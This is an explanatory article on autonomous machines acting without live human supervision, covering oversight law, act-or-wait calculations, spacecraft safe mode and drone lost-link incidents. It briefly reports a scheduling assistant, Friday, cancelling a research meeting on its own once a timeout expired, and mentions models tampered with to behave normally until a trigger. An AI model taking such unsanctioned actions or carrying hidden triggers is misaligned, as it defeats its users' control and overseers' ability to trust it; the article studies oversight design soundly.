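# Autonomous systems without live supervision, under uncertainty, poor communication and doubtful integrity

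## What it means for a machine to act without live supervision

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses at least some of its own actions. Most such systems have engineers who set limits, operators who watch a screen, and investigators who read the logs. Live supervision means that a human sees what the system is doing and can change or stop an action before it takes effect. If no one is watching or no one can intervene in time, the system is acting alone for as long as that lasts, regardless of how many people built it or will study it later. Examples include a probe behind a distant planet and a software agent that answers e-mail while its operators sleep.

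European Union law requires live supervision of high-risk AI systems. Under the AI Act's rule on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*), developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them during use, override them, and halt them in a safe state with a "stop" button. The Act applies only in part so far and takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. A safe state is a condition the system can hold without further help and with little harm. A stop button therefore works as intended only if someone is there to press it and a safe state exists, and many machines operate where one or both are missing.

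### Oversight before, during and after the event

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight from slower kinds in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. A radiologist who corrects an AI tool's report on one patient oversees it in real time. A developer who retrains the same tool after noticing that it has drifted over thousands of scans protects future patients, but doesn't help those whose scans were already misread.

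Real-time oversight commonly takes two forms. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish a human "in the loop", whose approval the system needs before it can proceed, from a human "on the loop", who watches and can interrupt. The two look much alike while the human is paying attention, but when the human is silent, a system with a human in the loop does not act, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead. A system's default action is what it does when no instruction or answer arrives, so the choice between these two forms is largely a choice of default.

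Oversight before the event consists of testing and of setting operating limits, which define where, when and under what conditions a system may act alone, and what it may do. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) start from the human-factors researcher Thomas Sheridan's division of a supervisor's job into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Only monitoring and intervening happen while the system is running. They argue that approving every action of an AI agent that handles dozens of messages an hour would defeat the purpose of delegating, so most of the human's work has to move to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

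It is disputed how well rules set beforehand and review afterwards can replace live supervision. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions open to a general-purpose agent, and that reviewers who see only the output miss errors. They conclude that someone must judge the agent's conduct while it runs. There is some evidence that diagnosing a failure and preventing one are separate skills. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), Canale and Soulis took runs in which AI agents did back-office work for a simulated online shop, rewound each run to a chosen step, replaced one action and let the same agent continue. In one task, models chose the step after reading a whole run that they knew had failed. In the other, models watched a run unfold without knowing how it would end, and could step in once, just before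 an irreversible act such as a refund. One model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was among the best at diagnosis after the event but the weakest of five live supervisors, with a gap of 14.5 points on the same runs. These supervisors were language models, so the result applies to human reviewers only by analogy.

### Why live supervision lapses

Distance is the clearest reason for a machine to act without live supervision. In November 2026 NASA's Voyager 1 probe reached one light-day from Earth, as Gohd (2026) reported in *1 light-day from Earth! NASA's Voyager 1 probe hits huge milestone*. A signal now takes 24 hours to reach the probe, so a question and its answer take two days, and a better radio cannot shorten that delay.

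Speed can also rule out live supervision, even at close range. Sharma and Pursiainen cite power grids, where software balances loads within milliseconds to stop a failure from spreading, too fast for a human to take part. But somebody chose to let the software act at that speed. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that letting a system run faster than humans can respond is itself a decision to give away control, and should count as an irreversible one.

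When a system takes too many actions, people cannot supervise them all, even if each is slow enough for a person to check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that humans cannot approve every step in long chains of agent actions, and recommends fixed points at which a human decides, chosen according to the risk and reversibility of the step. Questions then queue for the person at those points. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one human who is only sometimes available and answers at most one question at a time. They prove that no ranking that assesses each agent separately can be optimal, because which question should be answered next depends on all the others waiting.

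Communication can also fail. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone for inspecting underground mines, where there is no GPS and the signal may drop. Its designers worked on a function that makes the drone retrace its flight path and land. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) reports that some weapons makers build in limited autonomy to take over when jamming cuts the operator's link.

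The contact gap is the time during which a system cannot get an answer from a human or from its partners. In normal operation, Voyager's controllers know the length of this gap to the minute. The operator of a jammed drone does not know whether the link will return in ten seconds or never, and this uncertainty considerably affects what the drone should do in the meantime.

### Three difficulties, and a damp ceiling

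Acting without live supervision is a large problem for a machine because of three different kinds of ignorance. It would be a small problem if the machine had all the relevant information. A household example shows how the three kinds differ. Someone looking after a neighbour's flat notices a damp patch on the ceiling while the owner is on a long flight.

The patch may be an old stain or a fresh leak. This is uncertainty about the world, and further checks, such as touching the plaster or coming back in an hour, can reduce it. Machines face the same uncertainty about their own actions. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes AI agents that press a button on a web page and cannot tell whether it worked, because the page has not refreshed or the service returned an unclear reply. The paper proposes that the agent check a limited number of times and then hand over to a person.

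Suppose instead that the leak is obvious, but a second neighbour also has a key, may already have called a plumber, and is not answering the phone. The flat-sitter understands the problem but still does not know whether to call a plumber, since calling could bring two and not calling could bring none. This is degraded coordination, in which communication between parties is late, partial, contradictory or absent. Examining the ceiling more closely would not help, but an agreement made last week about who calls the plumber would have.

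Then the sitter gets a text from an unknown number. The sender claims to be the owner, using a borrowed phone, and asks the sitter to let in a plumber who will ring at four. The message is clear and on time, but the sitter can't tell whether it is genuine. This is a case of doubtful integrity. Integrity means that data, commands and components are what they appear to be, neither faulty nor tampered with. Further texts from the same number would barely help, so the sitter needs to check some other way.

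The sitter can make two kinds of mistake. Letting in a burglar is a missed fault, in which bad data is accepted as good. Turning away the real plumber during a leak is a false rejection, in which good data is rejected as bad. Making a given check stricter reduces missed faults but increases false rejections, which can far outnumber the faults caught when bad data is rare. In an invented example, one message in 1,000 is false, and a check catches 95% of the false ones but also rejects 2% of the genuine ones. Out of 100,000 messages, it stops 95 false ones, lets 5 through, and rejects 1,998 genuine ones. A machine that halts at every rejection would halt needlessly about 21 times for each justified halt. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a halt does and what a false message could do.

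The source of bad data also matters. Sharma and Pursiainen separate weaknesses inside a machine, such as worn sensors and software defects, from hostile interference, and add a mixed class in which outside pressure exploits an internal weakness. Failures from wear are not timed to do harm, but an attacker chooses the moment and can tamper with a model so that it behaves normally until a trigger arrives.

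A cautious sitter might ask three other residents about the plumber and hear all three vouch for him. But if they are all relying on the same post in the building's group chat, the sitter has only one piece of evidence. Engineers call the similar problem in machines common-cause failure, where one cause makes many units or safeguards fail together. To prevent this, the design in a nuclear inspection project that Farrell and colleagues describe calls for a robot's safety system to be physically separate from its control system and independent of it. A second copy of the same safeguard protects against random faults, but hardly at all against a flaw both copies share.

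### When to act and when to wait

A small calculation shows what is at stake in the choice between acting at once and waiting for a human. Let *p* be the chance that the machine's own choice is wrong and *L* the loss if it is. Let waiting cost *c* per minute, and let the answer take *d* minutes. Assume for now that the human would catch every error. Acting at once then costs *p* × *L* on average, and waiting costs *c* × *d*, so acting at once is better only when

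*p* × *L* < *c* × *d*.

Suppose an error would cause a loss of 1,000, the chance of error is 1%, and each minute of waiting loses another 1. Acting at once has an expected loss of 10, so the machine should do so only if the wait would exceed 10 minutes. If doubt about the integrity of its data raises the chance of error to 10%, the expected loss rises to 100, and the machine should be willing to wait up to 100 minutes.

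With a half-hour wait, then, the same machine should act in the first case and hold still in the second, although the stakes and the loss from delay are the same in both. "When in doubt, stop" and "carry on unless told otherwise" are each right for some values and wrong for others. Waiting is also a course of action, and it causes a loss of *c* × *d*. That loss is tiny for a probe coasting in safe mode (a spacecraft's low-activity fallback) and enormous for a power grid with a spreading fault.

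The rule is a stripped-down case of a model by Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. In their version the value of a decision made at time *t* is its expected quality minus a wait cost that grows with *t*, and one averages this over all the times at which a reply might come:

expected value = ∫ P(*t*) × [EQ(*t*) − W(*t*)] d*t*.

P(*t*) is the probability density of a reply at time *t*, EQ(*t*) is the expected quality of the decision, and W(*t*) is the loss from having waited. The simple rule follows if the human is perfect, the reply time is fixed at *d*, and W grows by *c* each minute.

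A small chance of a long silence can make waiting worse than acting at once, even if an answer usually arrives quickly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the human answers after 5 minutes nine times in ten, and otherwise only after 24 hours. The average wait is 148.5 minutes, nearly all of it from the rare silence. With a 10% chance of error, the expected loss is 148.5 from waiting and 100 from acting at once. Asking, waiting 5 minutes, and then acting if nobody has replied looks far better than either, with an expected loss of 5 + 0.1 × 100, or 15.

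Scerri and colleagues tried roughly that plan, and it went badly. For over six months, their research institute ran a set of software assistants, each called Friday, that moved meetings and ordered lunch for the staff. When an early version had learned to leave a decision to its user, it waited indefinitely for an answer, leaving colleagues waiting in meeting rooms. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. Performance improved, but then one of the assistants cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit expired. Waiting without a reply had not improved the program's judgement, and wrongly cancelling the meeting was a serious mistake.

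They fixed this by adding moves that delay a decision and do little harm, such as postponing a meeting by 15 minutes and asking again, and by having the program plan the whole sequence ahead. The planning was also necessary because another Friday had postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Many sensible defaults in other machines also delay a decision, and they work only while delay does little harm.

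### What the calculation leaves out

If a human reviewer catches only a share *h* of the mistakes, waiting removes only that share of the expected loss, and the condition for acting becomes *h* × *p* × *L* < *c* × *d*. With a reviewer who catches half, the 10-minute threshold in the example falls to 5 minutes. The share also depends on how often the machine refers actions to the reviewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard program that refers five actions a day with one that refers five hundred. By the three-hundredth routine approval, the reviewer is tired and clicking by habit, so the second guard's outcome is worse despite the additional oversight. That result comes from modelling, not tests on people, but it fits the research on automation bias that Mitchell and colleagues review. Gaube and colleagues add that overseers sometimes introduce mistakes, in which case waiting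 can make a decision worse.

The cost of delay seldom rises at a constant rate. It may stay low and then jump at the decision deadline, when failing to decide has consequences of its own. Suppose waiting costs 1 per minute, with a further 500 added at minute 8, and the answer will take 9 minutes. At a 1% chance of error, the simple rule favours waiting because it compares a waiting cost of 9 with an expected error cost of 10, but the true cost of waiting is 509. Scerri and colleagues also assume that the wait cost stops growing after the deadline, which oddly implies that a machine that has missed its deadline has no reason to hurry.

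An agent can also keep working while it waits for approval. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends that an agent suspend only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval and carry on with the rest, which lowers *c* and leaves the safeguard in place.

Averages handle irreversible losses poorly. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 and a one-in-100,000 chance of losing a million both have an expected loss of 10, but an agency that loses its only spacecraft cannot repeat the gamble until the results average out. If a mistake is reversible, the machine can act now and a human who answers an hour later can still correct it, so *L* shrinks to the repair plus any harm done in that hour. Whether a mistake is reversible depends a lot on design. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines 695 incidents with deployed AI agents and finds that what users could see, stop and undo depended on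 how the agent was set up, not only on the underlying model. Inaction can also do harm that is hard to undo, such as letting a flat flood, so none of this is a general argument against acting.

The calculation also fails when many units share an error, because it treats each machine separately. If each of 1,000 vehicles has a 1% chance of being stuck and the causes are independent, about 10 are stuck at a time. With a single common cause, none are stuck 99 times in 100, and all of them are stuck once in 100. The average is the same, but a help desk that frees 10 vehicles an hour clears 10 stuck vehicles in an hour and 1,000 in 100 hours. An event that makes many machines uncertain at once therefore also lengthens the wait for an answer, so *p* and *d* rise together, as they did for robotaxis during a blackout in San Francisco.

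Errors can cluster in time as well as across units. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) studied logs of coding agents and a set of benchmark runs, and found that models that included earlier incidents predicted later ones better than models that left them out. They call the analysis exploratory, and their labels for the coding errors are provisional. If the pattern holds, a 1% chance of error estimated at the start of a task can't be relied on just after a mistake, and an unwatched machine may make a run of errors before anyone updates the estimate.

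### Five facts for comparing machines

Real systems rarely have a known *p* or *L*, but one can usually find out five simpler facts about them. These are enough to compare a space probe with an insulin pump or a group of AI agents.

| Fact | What to ask | Where it enters the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Contact gap | How long is the system out of contact with any human or partner who could answer? | The wait, *d* |
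| Decision deadline | How soon does not deciding have consequences of its own? | The point where the cost of waiting jumps |
| Safe state | Can the system hold some condition without further help and with little harm? | The cost per minute, *c* |
| Reversibility | What can someone undo afterwards, and at what price? | The loss, *L* |
| Integrity check | How does the system tell sound data and commands from faulty or forged ones, and does it lean towards missed faults or false rejections? | The chance of error, *p* |

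## Safe mode and the command-loss timer in spacecraft out of contact

Nobody can supervise a deep-space probe live, because signals take too long to travel. Those from the Cassini orbiter at Saturn took well over an hour to reach Earth. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, an overview of practice at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), gives the example of a valve that sticks open after the probe has pressurised its fuel tanks. The pressure could reach a catastrophic level before the first data showing the problem arrived on Earth, so only an onboard system could close the valve in time.

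Light delay is often a smaller part of the contact gap than the wait between scheduled sessions. Probes communicate with Earth through the Deep Space Network, NASA's worldwide set of large radio dishes. Morgan calls continuous monitoring impractical because dish time and round-the-clock staff are both expensive, so teams hear from many probes only in scheduled sessions. If a probe one light-hour away had a session every three days (an invented schedule), a fault would go unseen for a day and a half on average, and light delay would add one hour. In *Engineering Resilient Space Systems* (2013), Murray, Day and colleagues expected better dishes to make contact only marginally more frequent.

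Their report also gives a test for whether people can handle a fault: they must be able to adapt to it faster than its effects spread. JPL divides the work between people and spacecraft accordingly. Morgan's rule is that engineers should automate a response only where people on the ground cannot act in time. Even then, people on the ground diagnose the fault and return the probe to normal operation.

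### From a sensor reading to safe mode

The on-board part of this arrangement, called fault protection, consists of monitors and responses. A monitor compares a measurement, such as tank pressure or voltage, with a threshold, and requests a response only after a set number of consecutive readings beyond it. Engineers call this requirement a persistence filter.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a sensor reports once a second and one reading in 1,000 is a meaningless spike. A monitor that reacted to every spike would raise about 86 false alarms a day. If it waited for three spikes in a row, and the spikes were independent, it would raise about one every 32 years, but it would react two seconds later. This filter does not help when a sensor is stuck at a high value, so some monitors also detect dead sensors and ignore them. A very long filter makes the monitor respond late to a real emergency,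 or not at all if the readings dip back below the threshold and reset the count.

Some responses are specific, such as switching to a backup unit. Cassini's protection against a power failure worked in two layers. If one of its three nuclear generators shorted out, the fast lower layer, the power system's own software, would isolate all three, switch off every non-essential device and restart the main computer. Software on the main computer would then reconnect the healthy generators and start safe mode. Cassini needed the lower layer because a total loss of power would also stop the main computer, which ran safe mode.

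Safe mode is the general-purpose response. The probe switches off what it does not need and abandons its stored list of commands. It turns to an attitude that keeps its temperature within limits and, if it is solar-powered, keeps its panels on the Sun. It then sets up a radio link at a low data rate, usually through a low-gain antenna, whose wide beam tolerates poor pointing, and waits for commands. Details vary by mission. When the Jupiter orbiter Juno went into safe mode in April 2025, it rebooted its computer, shut down nonessential functions and pointed its antenna at Earth, according to JPL's *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode*.

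This default action requires hardly any diagnosis. JPL's *Rebooting Resembles February Event* (2009), about the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, describes safe mode as the precaution a spacecraft is programmed to take when it has no more specific response to a condition. The same response works for so many faults because a coasting probe needs no engine to keep going, and little is lost in an hour of waiting except observations. A spacecraft in safe mode must still authenticate commands, and SPARTA, a catalogue of attacks on spacecraft and defences against them, calls for both authentication and encryption to stay on.

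JPL's designers also accept some large gaps to keep the software predictable. Morgan writes that they assume one fault at a time, and treat any further alarm during a response as a symptom of the original fault. They don't generally require protection against design errors, sabotage or operator mistakes.

### When silence may mean a broken radio

Waiting for instructions works only if the probe can receive them. Its receiver may have failed, its antenna may be pointing the wrong way, or a faulty command may have switched the radio off. On board, each of these faults looks the same as a week when nobody on Earth sent a command.

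The command-loss timer settles the question by assumption. It counts down continuously, usually from several days, and every command from the ground resets it. If it reaches zero, the software treats the silence as a fault in the probe's own ability to hear, and starts trying other settings. Morgan sets out the order on Cassini:

1. The probe enters safe mode, turns its high-gain antenna towards the Sun, and waits 15 hours for a command.
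2. It swaps radio units and antennas in groups, with a pause of five to seven hours after each group so that controllers can try the new configuration.
3. If nothing has worked, it switches to its other main computer and goes through the list again.

The Sun is a sensible target because it is easy to find and, seen from Saturn, Earth is never more than about 6 degrees from it. As soon as a command gets through, the search stops and the probe stays in the configuration that worked.

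Designers make most fault responses switch themselves off after a final attempt, because a false alarm could otherwise keep them running forever. The command-loss response is the exception and repeats indefinitely, because stopping would leave a spacecraft that can't receive commands out of contact, and each step does little harm if the alarm was false. Cassini's timer triggered only steps that a later command could reverse. The office assistant that cancelled a research meeting when its five minutes ran out had a similar timer, but it triggered a much worse action.

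A command-loss timer of several days would be far too long for a drone, which has to react to a lost link within seconds. On a probe, a short timer would trigger needless hardware swaps whenever there was a long gap between commands. With a long timer, a probe that can't receive commands waits longer before it starts swapping hardware to restore the link.

Voyager 2 had another fallback, one that did not depend on detecting a fault. On July 21, 2023, a planned series of commands from NASA's controllers mistakenly pointed the probe's antenna 2 degrees away from Earth, cutting off contact in both directions. Nothing on board had broken, and a monitor comparing the antenna's direction with the commanded direction would have detected no mismatch, because the command itself was wrong. But the probe was programmed to reorient itself towards Earth several times a year, regardless of what had happened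 in between. The next reorientation was due on October 15, which limited the gap in contact to 86 days.

NASA did not have to wait for the scheduled turn. At the start of August its dishes picked up the probe's faint carrier signal, and controllers used the high-power transmitter near Canberra to send a correction strong enough to reach the misaligned antenna. The signal took about 18.5 hours each way, and data began to arrive again on August 4. The scheduled turn made it reasonable to make an attempt that was unlikely to work, since failure would have done little harm.

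### How often probes stop, and for how long

The best record of safe mode events comes from a JPL team led by Travis Imken, which published an analysis in 2018. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019), in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, describe the team's database of 240 entries from 21 interplanetary spacecraft, beginning with Galileo, launched in 1989. They trained a statistical model on it to predict the next event from facts such as a mission's size, destination and age. On events held back for testing, the model's average predictions ranged from about 150 to 600 days between events, and from 40 to 130 hours for recovery.

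Taken at face value, those ranges mean a probe is out of action roughly 0.3% (40 hours every 600 days) to 3.6% (130 hours every 150 days) of the time. Individual missions fit reasonably well. In June 2009 the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter entered safe mode for the sixth time since November 2006, or about once every five months. *Kepler experienced 'safe mode' event* (2010) reports that the space telescope's engineers allowed for up to 12 lost days of science a year, about 3.3%.

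The model is much weaker at predicting any particular event. Its mean squared error on the test data implies that it typically misses the time between events by about 260 days, which is as long as many of the intervals it predicts. Pujari and colleagues acknowledge significant error and blame it partly on the small dataset. They also assume that events are independent and never come in cascades. That assumption failed for Juno, which entered safe mode about an hour before its closest approach to Jupiter and again 45 minutes after it.

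The JPL team's own fit used a simpler curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of going a time *t* without an event is

R(*t*) = exp[−(*t*/θ)^β].

Here θ sets the timescale. The risk is constant if β is 1, but if β is below 1 it is highest soon after the last event and then declines. Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019), a blog post that draws on the study, puts the chance of a safe mode within 200 days at 60%. If the risk were constant, the chance within a year would be about 81%. Mission planners should therefore expect safe mode to interrupt a mission.

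Signal travel takes up only a minor part of a recovery. Pujari and colleagues count the whole period from the fault until normal work resumes, including the wait for the next contact session, the investigation, the fix, and staff delays. A signal's round trip to Saturn takes under three hours, so people would spend most of a 40-hour recovery there waiting for a dish or working out what happened. The wait *d* in the earlier calculation is therefore far longer than distance alone suggests, but it is tolerable because the loss per minute, *c*, is so low.

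For a probe with electric propulsion, *c* is higher. These engines are weak and have to run for weeks or months at a time, so a few days in safe mode can leave the probe off its planned route. *Initial Guess Generation for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design with Robustness to Missed-Thrust-Events* (2025) uses the JPL distributions to design routes that still work after such an outage. Allowing for a single outage covers about 90% of the scenarios over 98 days of continuous thrust.

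### SOHO and MAVEN

SOHO, a Sun-watching spacecraft run by NASA and the European Space Agency, was close enough for live supervision. It is about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, a distance radio signals cover in five seconds, and controllers had data for most of the emergency that nearly destroyed it in June 1998.

The agencies' joint investigation board found that the trouble began with faulty command sequences sent during gyroscope maintenance. Gyroscope B was on a setting that made its readings 20 times too high, which triggered a false alarm and put SOHO into its version of safe mode. Gyroscope A, which the safe mode relied on to control the spacecraft's roll, was not spinning. Controllers corrected the setting on B. Later they noticed that A and B disagreed, concluded that B had failed, and turned it off, but B had been correctly measuring a real roll. With B off, the thrusters spun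 the spacecraft faster until its solar panels no longer received sunlight, and it lost power and contact with Earth.

When two sensors disagree, one is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't reveal which. The controllers could have settled the matter by checking whether gyroscope A was spinning. The board found that doing so at any time in more than five hours would have prevented the loss. Safe mode had given the controllers time to check, but they acted on a wrong diagnosis and switched off gyroscope B. The human's share of caught errors, *h*, was worse than zero in this case, since SOHO would have been better off if they had left B on.

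The loss of MAVEN, a NASA orbiter that had studied the Martian atmosphere since 2014, shows a different weakness. On December 6, 2025, it passed behind Mars with every system working normally. The planet blocked contact for only 20 to 30 minutes, as CBS News' *NASA declares end of mission for long-lasting Mars orbiter* (2026) reports, but the Deep Space Network found no signal when MAVEN should have reappeared. Engineers later recovered a fragment of data from recordings made for a radio experiment. It showed that MAVEN was in safe mode and rotating 2.7 times a minute.

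At that rate the panels could not collect enough sunlight and the antenna could not hold a link. The batteries would have drained quickly, according to CBS News. Controllers sent commands blind to restart the computer, without success. On June 3, 2026, NASA announced that a review board had judged the spacecraft unrecoverable. The cause was still under investigation, and a final report was due later in the year. The published findings do not establish whether the spin triggered safe mode or began after it.

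Either way, safe mode did not make MAVEN safe. Switching devices off makes the batteries last longer, but the spacecraft can stay safe only if it can also stop rotating and face the Sun. A command-loss timer set to several days, like Cassini's, would probably not have helped either, because the batteries would have been flat before it expired.

### Burns that must not stop

A probe arriving at a planet has to fire its engine near its closest approach to slow down enough for gravity to capture it. If the engine stops too early, the probe flies past, and it may never get another chance. Coasting quietly is a safe state on the way there but loses the mission during the burn. (A lander on its way down has no safe state at all.)

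Hayden and Tumer (2005), in *Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events*, call an event critical if it must succeed for the mission to meet its goals, and "hard" if failure is irreversible. If stopping during a hard event is certain to lose the mission, and continuing loses it with probability *q*, then continuing is better for any *q* below 1, even if the readings are alarming.

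Operating limits therefore change with the phase of the mission, and Morgan ranks completing a critical event above the safety of the spacecraft until the event is over. Operators can disable monitors that would do harm during the event, but some fault protection remains. If a fault interferes with a critical sequence, the sequence pauses while a response deals with the fault and then continues, whereas a routine sequence stays cancelled until people restart it.

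In December 1998, fault protection on the NEAR probe, bound for the asteroid Eros, aborted the main engine burn because sideways acceleration had exceeded a safety threshold. Hayden and Tumer's table of mishaps attributes this to the engine's normal start-up jolt and a threshold set too low for that spacecraft. The sensor measured the acceleration correctly, so a better integrity check on its data would not have helped.

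The abort also went wrong, because its script lacked a command. The probe began to tumble, firing its thrusters thousands of times and wasting fuel. Because Eros has much weaker gravity than most planets, NEAR could return for a second attempt, and it entered orbit in February 2000, about a year late.

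## Drones that lose their control link

A drone that loses its control link has to keep flying, unlike a space probe, which can coast for days. It uses up fuel or battery, shares the air with other aircraft, and may be flying over people. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) describes such losses as routine and reports that crews almost always regain control soon afterwards. Because they sometimes don't, the drone needs a plan for a long loss of contact.

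The control link is the radio connection, direct or by satellite, between a drone and its ground control station. One half carries commands up to the drone, and the other, the return link, carries its position, engine readings and pictures down. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* of a Predator drone lost in 2017 uses "lost link" to mean losing the ability to monitor and control the aircraft, which amounts to losing live supervision. Either half can fail alone. An earlier Air Force investigation covers a Predator that lost its return link over Afghanistan in July 2011 and presumably crashed. If only the return link fails, commands may still reach the drone, but its crew can't see what it is doing and its receiver will detect no fault.

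### The usual sequence, and whom it endangers

The crew loads a lost-link procedure before the flight. Details vary, but the drone usually works through some of these steps in roughly this order:

| Step | Purpose | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last heading and height | Give a brief fade time to pass | Anyone ahead, since no pilot can steer around them |
| Climb | Get above hills or buildings that block the radio | Aircraft at the heights the drone climbs through |
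| Circle | Stay where others can predict the drone's position | Traffic that needs the same airspace |
| Fly a stored route | Reach a place where a crew can regain control or the drone can land | Traffic that has moved onto the route since the crew loaded it |
| Land automatically | Remove the need for a link | People and aircraft at the landing site |
| End the flight, by parachute or deliberate crash | Stop a drone that cannot get home from wandering | People on the ground |

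Circling is the closest a drone can get to a safe state in the air, but it can circle only while it has fuel. Suppose a drone has fuel for 60 minutes, needs 25 to get home and must keep 10 in reserve. It can circle for 25 minutes before it must decide what to do next. If it circles any longer, it may have to land somewhere else. It makes sense to put reversible steps first, because a drone can reverse a climb or a turn when the link returns, but not a parachute landing.

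The procedure also helps everyone else in the area. Air traffic controllers can't ask a silent drone what it will do next, but they can clear the airspace ahead of it if they know its stored route and it keeps to that route. An agreement made beforehand replaces the missing messages, as it could have in the leaking flat. (The drone must also know where it is, and false satellite signals can mislead it about that.)

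A procedure that suits one phase of flight can be dangerous in another. In September 2020 an MQ-9A Reaper was rolling along a runway in Kuwait after landing when it lost its satellite uplink. According to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, which investigated, this happened after another crew tried to launch a different MQ-9A on the same line-of-sight frequency. The Reaper's built-in lost-link procedure called for full power and a take-off. It ran off the runway and suffered catastrophic damage. Climbing is a reasonable default in flight, but this aircraft was already on the ground and could have braked.

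### How long to wait before declaring a loss

A drone can detect a lost link by listening for a heartbeat, a short signal that the ground station sends at regular intervals. If a set number of heartbeats in a row fail to arrive, the drone declares the link lost. That number sets the timeout. This check works like the persistence filters on spacecraft, except that it counts missing signals instead of bad readings. A short timeout can make the drone abandon a working link, while a long one lets it keep flying as if it were still connected after the link is lost.

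Take an invented link that sends one heartbeat per second and loses 10% of them, each independently of the others. A false alarm after *k* misses needs one heartbeat that arrives followed by *k* that don't, so the expected number in a flight of *N* seconds is about

*N* × 0.9 × 0.1^*k*.

On ten-hour flights (36,000 seconds each), a drone with a limit of five misses raises about one false alarm every three flights. With a limit of ten, it raises about one every 300,000 flights. At 40 metres per second, the drone travels 200 metres before reacting with a limit of five, and 400 metres with a limit of ten. If a light aircraft is approaching head-on at 60 metres per second, the gap between them shrinks by 500 or 1,000 metres in that time.

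These figures make ten misses look like the better choice over open country, but they assume that losses are independent, and real losses aren't. A hill blocks the signal for as long as the drone is behind it, and the drone's own wing can block it throughout a turn. A second transmitter on the same frequency, as in Kuwait, interferes until someone switches it off. Breaking Defense (2011) reported a dispute over the Fire Scout, a US Navy helicopter drone. A Pentagon tester had counted a mission as incomplete if the data link dropped out for five minutes in five hours, and an admiral rejected that standard. Five minutes is less than 2% of such a mission, but it amounts to 300 missed heartbeats in a row, which would essentially never happen if losses were independent.

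Heartbeat losses that come in bursts trigger many more alarms, even at the same average loss rate. Suppose the overall loss stays at 10%, but after each lost heartbeat the next one has a 50% chance of being lost too. The five-miss limit now produces about 110 alarms in ten hours instead of 0.3, and the ten-miss limit produces three or four instead of almost none. Bringing the number back below 0.3 requires a limit of 14 misses, and the drone flies 560 metres before reaching it. An engineer who knew only the average loss rate would therefore set the timeout much too short.

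In this example, the next heartbeat arrives on average two seconds after the alarm. A drone that started its lost-link procedure at every alarm and cancelled it at every heartbeat would keep switching in and out of the procedure. Engineers usually prevent this by making the procedure harder to cancel than to start, for instance by requiring a steady run of heartbeats first. The first of the three accidents below shows why the return of a link needs to be handled as carefully as its loss.

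### A command at the wrong moment: the Fire Scout, 2010

On August 2, 2010, Navy operators lost contact with a Fire Scout about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010) reports that it was programmed to return to base. Instead, it flew 23 miles north-northwest and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. According to a Navy spokesman in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, it was about 40 miles from the city. The operators regained control after 20 minutes by switching to another ground station.

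The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the helicopter depart from its stored procedure. The Register, drawing on reports in *Aviation Week*, reports that a command reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine and caused it to abandon the routine. If that is right, the software treated a single command as proof that the link had recovered. Cassini's software did the same, but a probe can safely wait for the next command, while the helicopter was left flying with no pilot in control and no routine to follow.

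The helicopter's transponder, the device that identifies an aircraft to air traffic control, signalled lost communications, so controllers knew about the problem. But they could not know where the helicopter would go, because it was no longer following its procedure. In Agence France-Presse's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010), Admiral Sandy Winnefeld, who commanded US air defences, says the choice was to let it run out of fuel and "hopefully crash in a farmer's field", or to shoot it down. Fighters were about to take off when word came that the operators had control, although Winnefeld said the military was "not close" to shooting. The Register mentions a Reaper over Afghanistan that a US fighter did shoot down, before it could cross a border.

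The Pentagon's testers had already called the link "not reliable" in their 2009 assessment, *VTUAV (Fire Scout)*, and said it was still unclear whether the problem was confined to the development aircraft. Testers therefore needed to try the lost-link routine with an intermittent signal, because only cutting the link would never produce a command that arrived at the wrong moment.

### Eight hours without a pilot: the Shadow, 2017

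The US Army's Shadow is a 450-pound surveillance drone that soldiers launch from a catapult. On January 31, 2017, one lost its connection soon after launch from Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona. CBS News' *Army drone missing from Arizona found in Colorado* reports that a search found nothing and that the Army concluded the drone had probably crashed and disintegrated nearby. Nine days after the launch, a hiker found the drone, missing a wing, in a tree west of Denver.

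The drone had flown about 630 miles, although its ground station could control it only within 77 miles. Radar tracked it for the first 400 miles, which took about five hours and ten minutes, according to data the Civil Air Patrol gave Stars and Stripes. At that speed the whole flight would have lasted a little over eight hours, close to the limit of the drone's endurance, so it may well have flown until it was nearly out of fuel.

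The Shadow's software could return it to its launch point if it lost its link, but the Army has not publicly explained why that didn't happen. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on policy for unmanned systems, thought it reasonable to suppose that the drone had kept its last heading. The radar track only partly fits this explanation, because the drone first flew east, then made a sharp 90-degree turn to the north after crossing into New Mexico. Strong winds from the southwest may have carried it further, but they don't readily explain the turn.

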